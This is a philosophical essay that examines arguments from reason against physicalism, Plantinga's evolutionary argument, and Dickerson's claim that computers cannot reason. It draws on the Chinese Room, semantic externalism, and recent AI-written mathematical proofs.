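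But a naturalist could also give up closure. She could say that when matter is organised into a living brain, a new power of reasoning emerges and affects what the brain does next. Taliaferro allows that someone might develop such a naturalism, and he aims his argument only at the kind that explains reasoning away. The emergentist view accepts something more than physics and chemistry, but not a spirit. Dickerson leaves this view out, so he can't infer "humans have spirits" from "physicalism is false".

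### Reliable brains and Plantinga's argument

According to AI and Faith's review, Dickerson also argues that if our thoughts are determined in advance, what we call reason is simply a psychological predisposition to believe a particular thing, and science becomes suspect as well. The blogger at Reasons for God has a similar worry about Dawkins, who explains religion by causes acting on children's brains. If every belief has causes like that, the blogger asks, what separates religion from science or from *The God Delusion*?

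Beliefs with physical causes differ in whether they depend on the facts they are about. A chemist who reads 7.2 on a working pH meter would have believed something else if the liquid had been more acidic. A child who believes in the local gods because the adults do would have believed in them whether or not they existed. A predisposition to believe what good instruments show is desirable in a scientist.

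Reliabilism turns this into a theory on which a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Nora's step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" never leads from truths to a falsehood, so a brain that takes such steps and avoids invalid ones can give her justified beliefs even if it is entirely physical. If reliabilism is right, physicalism does not make scientific results untrustworthy. But this doesn't show that scientists reason, since a good thermometer is reliable and infers nothing. Reliabilism therefore doesn't challenge premise 2.

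A physicalist should also be able to say why brains are reliable. Lewis thought that if natural selection produced our thinking, our thinking could reach the truth only by a fluke. Johnson replies that a mutation that lengthens a gazelle's legs may be a fluke, but it is no fluke that longer legs make the gazelle faster. He argues that the ability to form true beliefs likewise developed gradually as brains grew larger, along with abilities such as throwing a spear accurately.

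Plantinga doubts that natural selection would favour true beliefs at all, since it rewards behaviour that helps an animal survive and reproduce, whatever the animal believes. Let N be naturalism, E the claim that our mental faculties evolved as current theory describes, and R the claim that they are reliable. His argument has these steps:

1. The probability of R given N and E, written P(R | N & E), is low. In some versions he says it is inscrutable, meaning that nobody can tell what it is.
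2. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has a defeater for R, that is, a reason to stop believing it.
3. A defeater for R is also a defeater for every belief those faculties produce, including N and E.
4. So nobody can rationally accept N and E together.

The main answer is that false beliefs tend to produce bad behaviour. Oppy considers J. P. Moreland's suggestion that animals could survive equally well if they consistently perceived large things as small and small things as large. He replies that such animals would make mistakes about what to fight, flee and eat, and competitors who saw sizes correctly would replace them. Moreland could say that the animals' behaviour is also reversed, so that they flee from whatever looks small. But if large things cause a perception and the animal then does what suits large things, it is hard to see why it should count as a perception of smallness.

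This answer works only if what an animal believes affects what it does. If the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour, natural selection cannot favour true beliefs over false ones, and Plantinga's low probability looks reasonable. His argument is therefore most threatening to physicalists who cannot answer the objection that content has no such effect. If they can answer it, the first step of his argument is doubtful.

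Oppy responds differently to a later version, in which R covers only our beliefs about metaphysics. He grants that R is improbable but says it is improbable on any view, including theism, because metaphysicians agree about almost nothing. He adds that a person can admit this and still hold metaphysical beliefs with modest confidence. Someone who holds a hundred such beliefs with 55 per cent confidence in each should expect about 45 to be false. This is a fair reply, but a naturalist who relies on it alone must also be modest about naturalism, unless she has especially good evidence for it.

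### Does a spirit explain inference better?

Integrative dualism has one clear advantage. If Nora has an immaterial spirit that can affect her brain, closure is false, and her grasp of the argument can make a difference because physical causes do not fully account for what happens in her brain.

But a dualist also has to explain how her spirit gets from the premises to the conclusion. If the spirit's earlier states determine what it will believe, then non-physical causes fully account for the belief, and one can again ask whether the content makes any difference. If nothing determines the belief, it seems to be a matter of chance. Dickerson could say that responding to reasons is just what spirits do. That is a legitimate answer, since physicalist explanations also have to end somewhere, but it doesn't explain how spirits respond to reasons. Van Dyk is in a similar position. He offers what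 he calls a brief sketch of a conscious agent that grasps logical relations and is not reducible to its parts, and he says that the causation involved is not mechanistic.

A physicalist might then say that responding to reasons is just what some brains do. The dualist can answer that a brain always has electrical and chemical properties that seem enough to explain what it does without the content of its thoughts, whereas nobody knows of anything in a spirit that would make its understanding redundant. This is true, but partly because nobody knows much about how a spirit would work.

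The brain's part in reasoning is also a problem for the dualist. Alcohol and brain injuries make people worse at inference, which an integrative dualist can explain by the close union of body and spirit. Szalai mentions a further objection, that people draw many inferences unconsciously, through processes that natural causes surely determine. Defenders of the argument reply that these inferences often automatically repeat reasoning that someone first did consciously. Even if that is so, a brain that can repeat an inference on its own can carry out the steps, and the spirit is needed only for the understanding.

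If the argument is sound, it refutes only physicalism combined with causal closure. It leaves open integrative dualism, but also a naturalism in which reasoning emerges from the brain and acts on it. It does not establish theism either, since, as Szalai points out, it could equally support a spiritual worldview such as Taoism. To conclude that God made the spirits that reason, Dickerson needs a separate argument that a creator best explains them.

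## Dickerson's claim that computers cannot reason

Dickerson's other argument does not rely on causal closure. It starts from what computers can and cannot do, and he presented it in his lecture against Kurzweil. In Hilltop's account, the argument is roughly this:

1. Computers cannot reason.
2. If the computational view of mind is true, humans are computers.
3. So if the computational view is true, humans cannot reason.
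4. Humans do reason.
5. So the computational view is false.

The argument is valid. Premise 2 is only a statement of the computational view, and hardly anyone will deny premise 4, so whether the argument succeeds depends on premise 1.

Kurzweil could reverse the argument and say that humans reason and humans are computers, so some computers reason. This argument is also valid. Both sides agree that humans reason, so the question is whether "computers cannot reason" or "humans are computers" has better support. Dickerson can't defend his premise just by pointing out that no computer people have built has ever reasoned, because Kurzweil thinks humans themselves are computers that reason.

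Dickerson needs an argument for premise 1 that could persuade someone undecided about humans. Hilltop reports two. The first is that reason requires freedom and spirit, but anyone who already knew that could conclude that humans have spirits without mentioning computers. The second is that computers cannot tell good commands from bad ones and simply follow "preprogrammed instructions".

### Dawkins on obedient computers

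This second reason closely follows a passage by Dawkins, which Reasons for God quotes at length. Dawkins compares computers to perfectly drilled soldiers. Computers are useful because they obey any instruction in their own programming language, but for the same reason they obey harmful instructions. If a malicious program tells a computer to send copies of it to every address on the hard disk, the computer does so, and so do the computers that receive the copies. Dawkins thinks nobody could design a computer that was both usefully obedient and immune to infection.

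He then applies this to religion. Natural selection gave children a tendency to believe what their parents and elders tell them, since a child who had to test every warning would not live long. A trusting child cannot tell that "don't swim in the river, there are crocodiles" is good advice and "sacrifice a goat at the full moon or the crops will fail" is bad advice, because both come from trusted people who look equally serious.

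Dickerson uses this against Dawkins. If humans are computers and computers obey good and bad instructions alike, then, in Hilltop's summary, "social and doctrinal programming" defines what people are. Dawkins's atheism would then be as much a product of programming as the goat sacrifice.

Dawkins can answer the charge that his theory makes all beliefs equally credible in the same way a physicalist answers it about physical causes. All beliefs may come from programs, but some programs track the truth better than others. Suppose one email program opens every attachment, while another checks for known viruses and doesn't open suspicious files. Both do only what their code specifies, but the second catches far fewer infections. Similarly, a farmer might skip the sacrifice one year and see how the crops do. If the farmer's brain is a computer, it is running a better program than the child's. This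 doesn't show that Dawkins is right about God, for which he still needs evidence.

The email example also shows the flaw in the claim that computers can't tell good instructions from bad. Although a processor carries out whatever instruction comes next, a program made of such instructions can examine another program and reject it. Similarly, people can recognise bad advice even though a single nerve cell can't.

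### The universe as one computer

In the Lutterworth Press chapter on nature, Dickerson says that under physicalism the universe is one large computer. The hardware is the physical universe, the data are the current states of all its particles, and the program is the laws of physics, perhaps with quantum events as a random number generator. On this view, he argues against dumping toxic waste only because he is "programmed to do so". He adds that a computer has no goals of its own. A broken graphics card matters to the user, who is outside the system, but under naturalism nobody is outside the universe.

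If everything physical were part of a computer, it would help Dickerson a great deal. Many physicalists deny that humans are computers, so his argument from computers would otherwise not apply to them, but on this view it might seem to apply to them too.

The idea that the universe computes has serious defenders, including the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse. In *Zuse's Thesis*, Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak discuss his proposal that the universe is a computer governed by a few simple rules. They illustrate it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to four rules. Some patterns of several hundred thousand cells behave like universal Turing machines, which can run any program. The four rules determine everything that happens on the grid, but they are the same whatever a pattern computes, so anyone who wants to know what it is computing has to look at its own program.

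The same is true of ordinary computers. Two laptops obey the same laws of physics even when one plays chess and the other calculates a payroll. If a person's preferences come from a program, it is a program in this narrower sense, and it differs from person to person. Dickerson conflates the two senses when he claims that the laws of physics program him to oppose toxic dumping.

The word "computer" raises a similar problem. Dickerson's evidence that computers can't reason concerns devices that follow instructions someone wrote. If "computer" means anything that obeys physical law, premise 1 becomes the claim that nothing obeying physical law can reason. That is the conclusion of his argument from physical causation, and the fact that desktop computers follow instructions does not support it.

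Some philosophers go further and hold that being a computer is purely a matter of interpretation. According to Metanexus' *Materialism, Mind, and Meaning*, they accept that a painted wall runs every program, since it has enough molecules to match with the steps of any program. The essay, which defends the computational view, asks whether these philosophers would board an aeroplane with a piece of wall plugged in instead of a flight computer. They could reply that the wall lacks the right connections to the aeroplane. But if walls are computers, calling humans computers tells us little, so a defender of the computational view has to mean something narrower.

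### A machine that works by shape

The best objection to premise 1 uses a machine much simpler than a laptop. Suppose an engineer builds a device with a scanner, a printer and a tray of cards. When the scanner finds a card with the form "if … then …", it compares the marks between "if" and "then" with the marks on the other cards. If one matches exactly, the printer copies the marks after "then" onto a new card. So whenever the tray holds "P" and "if P then Q", the machine prints "Q". It responds only to the shapes of the marks, and would work just as well in a language nobody speaks.

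Let P be "a red flag is flying" and Q be "the ferry is cancelled", as in Nora's inference at the harbour. Logicians usually count "if P then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false, which gives four possible cases:

| P | Q | If P then Q | The machine's cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | Both starting cards are true, and so is "Q" |
| true | false | false | "If P then Q" is false |
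| false | true | true | "P" is false |
| false | false | true | "P" is false |

Both starting cards are true only in the first row, and the card the machine prints there is also true. In the second row, the flag is up but the ferry sails, so the machine has started from a false rule. In the last two rows there is no flag, so it has started from a false report. It may still print a true card in the third row, if the ferry has engine trouble, but only by luck. No row makes "P" and "if P then Q" true and "Q" false, so the machine cannot go from truths to a falsehood.

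By contrast, a machine that prints "P" whenever it holds "Q" and "if P then Q" can print a false card from two true ones. This happens in the third row of the truth table, where P is false and Q is true.

Logicians have proved the same kind of result, called soundness, for whole systems of rules that refer only to the shapes of symbols. Metanexus quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's motto for this, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself", where syntax is the form of the symbols and semantics is their meaning.

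The card machine shows that a physical process can follow logical relations. Every event in it has an ordinary physical cause, and every card it prints follows logically from cards it already holds, so the writer at Reasons for God was wrong to see a contradiction here.

It doesn't show that the machine reasons. Lewis required that a person see the premises as grounds for the conclusion, and the machine would follow the bad rule just as readily. But seeing that a step is valid can't always be a separate, earlier step. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion, and asks Achilles to add a third premise stating that the conclusion follows from them. Then he asks for a fourth, and he never reaches the conclusion. At some point a reasoner has to just draw the inference, as the machine does. Unlike the machine,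 Nora knows that the inference is about a ferry, and she can go back and ask whether it was a good one.

### Derived meaning

Reppert and other defenders of the argument from reason focus on that last difference. They say that the machine's symbols have only derived meaning, which a symbol has only because someone interprets it, as with ink on a page. The Stream's *Minds Aren't Computers, Computers Aren't Minds* makes the same point about ordinary computers, which have only "voltage states, designed by humans to represent words". On this view, the card machine no more concludes that the ferry is cancelled than a printed timetable does, because the engineer, not the machine, saw the reason for the step when she chose the rule.

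Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument of this kind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back sensible answers. The man doesn't understand a word, and Searle argued that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, as a processor is only one part of a computer. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not know any Chinese.

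An example in Metanexus seems to support Searle. A dry cleaner uses a program to sort customers alphabetically, and a shipping company uses the same program to sort destinations. Both lists include "Grimsby", which refers to a person in the first list and an English town in the second, and nothing in the program determines which it means.

A naturalist can agree and say that the rest of the world determines what the symbols are about. The cleaner has the name on her list because a Mr Grimsby brought in a coat, and the shipping company has it because parcels go to the town of Grimsby. This is semantic externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends on things outside the thinker. Suppose the engineer adds a camera that makes the card machine print "P" when there is a red flag at the harbour, and a motor that closes the ferry ramp when the machine prints "Q". The cards are now linked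 to flags and ferries whether or not anyone reads them.

Causal links alone don't explain how a machine can make a mistake. If a red towel on a balcony also sets off the camera, one could say that "P" means "red flag or red towel", and then the machine has made no mistake. Metanexus adopts the philosopher Ruth Millikan's answer, which is that things can have a proper function, something they are for, because of their history. Hearts are for pumping because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce. Similarly, a brain signal could be for detecting snakes, so it would be mistaken if a hose triggered it.

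The card machine gets its functions from its engineer, so Reppert may be right that its meaning is borrowed. But evolution and learning gave brains their functions without a human interpreter. If Millikan is right, a brain could be a computer whose symbols have meaning of their own. In that case, the objection from derived meaning shows that shuffling symbols isn't enough for reasoning, but it doesn't establish premise 1, that no computer can reason.

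This answer creates a problem for Kurzweil, because if meaning depends on history and surroundings, running the same program on other hardware doesn't by itself guarantee the same thoughts.

### What current AI changes

The complaint that computers only follow instructions dates back to Ada Lovelace in the nineteenth century, according to Metanexus, which also discusses Alan Turing's reply. Turing had proved that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. So even someone who knows exactly how a computer works can't always predict what it will do. This is a poor answer to Dickerson, though, because being unpredictable doesn't require reasoning, as dice show.

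Today's AI is a better answer to Dickerson. Instead of writing rules for each task, engineers train a large language model to predict enormous amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers whenever it predicts badly, and then train it further on the quality of its answers. The chips underneath still carry out fixed instructions, but these are mostly for arithmetic, and none of them specifies how to answer a letter or prove a theorem. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave and expects them to use judgment where instructions run out. That expectation doesn't prove that the models have judgment, but it does show how far OpenAI's engineers are from listing every step in advance.

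Mathematics gives stronger evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a theorem called VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers by almost the same formula as the better-known determinant. Determinants are quick to compute, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute permanents outgrows every fixed power of the grid's size. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so nobody could have programmed the steps of the proof in advance. Finding such a proof also requires dropping approaches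 that lead nowhere, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that computers can't tell good from bad.

Aaronson says both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof by its form. Lean is, in effect, a very large version of the card machine. It would accept a correct proof from any source, so its acceptance shows that the theorem is true, but not whether the model understood it.

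Dickerson could say that training is only an indirect way of programming. That is true in a loose sense, but it is also true of schooling, so he would need to explain why a student who learns from examples and corrections can go on to reason while a model that learns from them cannot.

So it is no longer true that computers only carry out steps that someone has laid out for them. Whether they understand what they are doing is a separate question. Tom Pashby, a philosopher at Dickerson's own college, Middlebury, argues in the announcement of a talk there that language models can be said to understand English because they have learned from how people actually use it. He thinks their skill at interpreting and writing computer programs is the best evidence against Searle. He also says that, unlike Searle's rule-followers, they are dynamical systems described by physics, but that is true of every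 computer, and his point about training is much better. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims more cautiously that the models have some key elements of understanding and lack others.

Mathematics complicates the reply about causal links. A camera can connect a symbol to a flag but not to a permanent. If thinking about something always required a causal link to it, human mathematicians couldn't think about permanents either. Perhaps understanding a permanent consists largely in being able to calculate with it, prove things about it and notice errors, all of which the models now do well. Someone who thinks understanding also requires conscious insight will not be persuaded. Pashby says the models think but denies that they are conscious, and Metanexus concedes that the computational view has no explanation of consciousness.

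More impressive proofs are unlikely to end this dispute. According to Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, people disagree about whether language models have humanlike abilities or only match patterns because they disagree deeply about what language and cognition are.

### The Waterloo debate and Dickerson on ChatGPT

In 2017 Dickerson debated his view with Orchard, who studies the brain's computations at the level of neurons. McEwan advertised the debate as "A Christian & Naturalistic Perspective" on whether the brain is a "computer made out of meat". Orchard's note for the University of Waterloo gives the date, topic and organiser (the Veritas Forum), but neither man's arguments.

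Dickerson has since commented on AI in AI and Faith's *Featured Interview*, after the release of ChatGPT. He says that he has never taught a class or done research in AI, and that he knows perhaps slightly more about its technical side than an average bystander. But he regards "Can computers reason?" as a philosophical question, which nobody can answer by pointing to a particular system such as ChatGPT.

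Dickerson has a point about understanding, since two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it understands any of it. But whether computers only follow preprogrammed instructions is a question about how they work, and particular systems are the right evidence for answering it. If Dickerson doesn't count a model's proof of a new theorem as evidence that computers can reason, he also can't count a computer's following a virus's instructions as evidence that they can't. Premise 1 then rests on his claim that reason requires freedom and spirit, which a defender of the computational view has no reason to grant.
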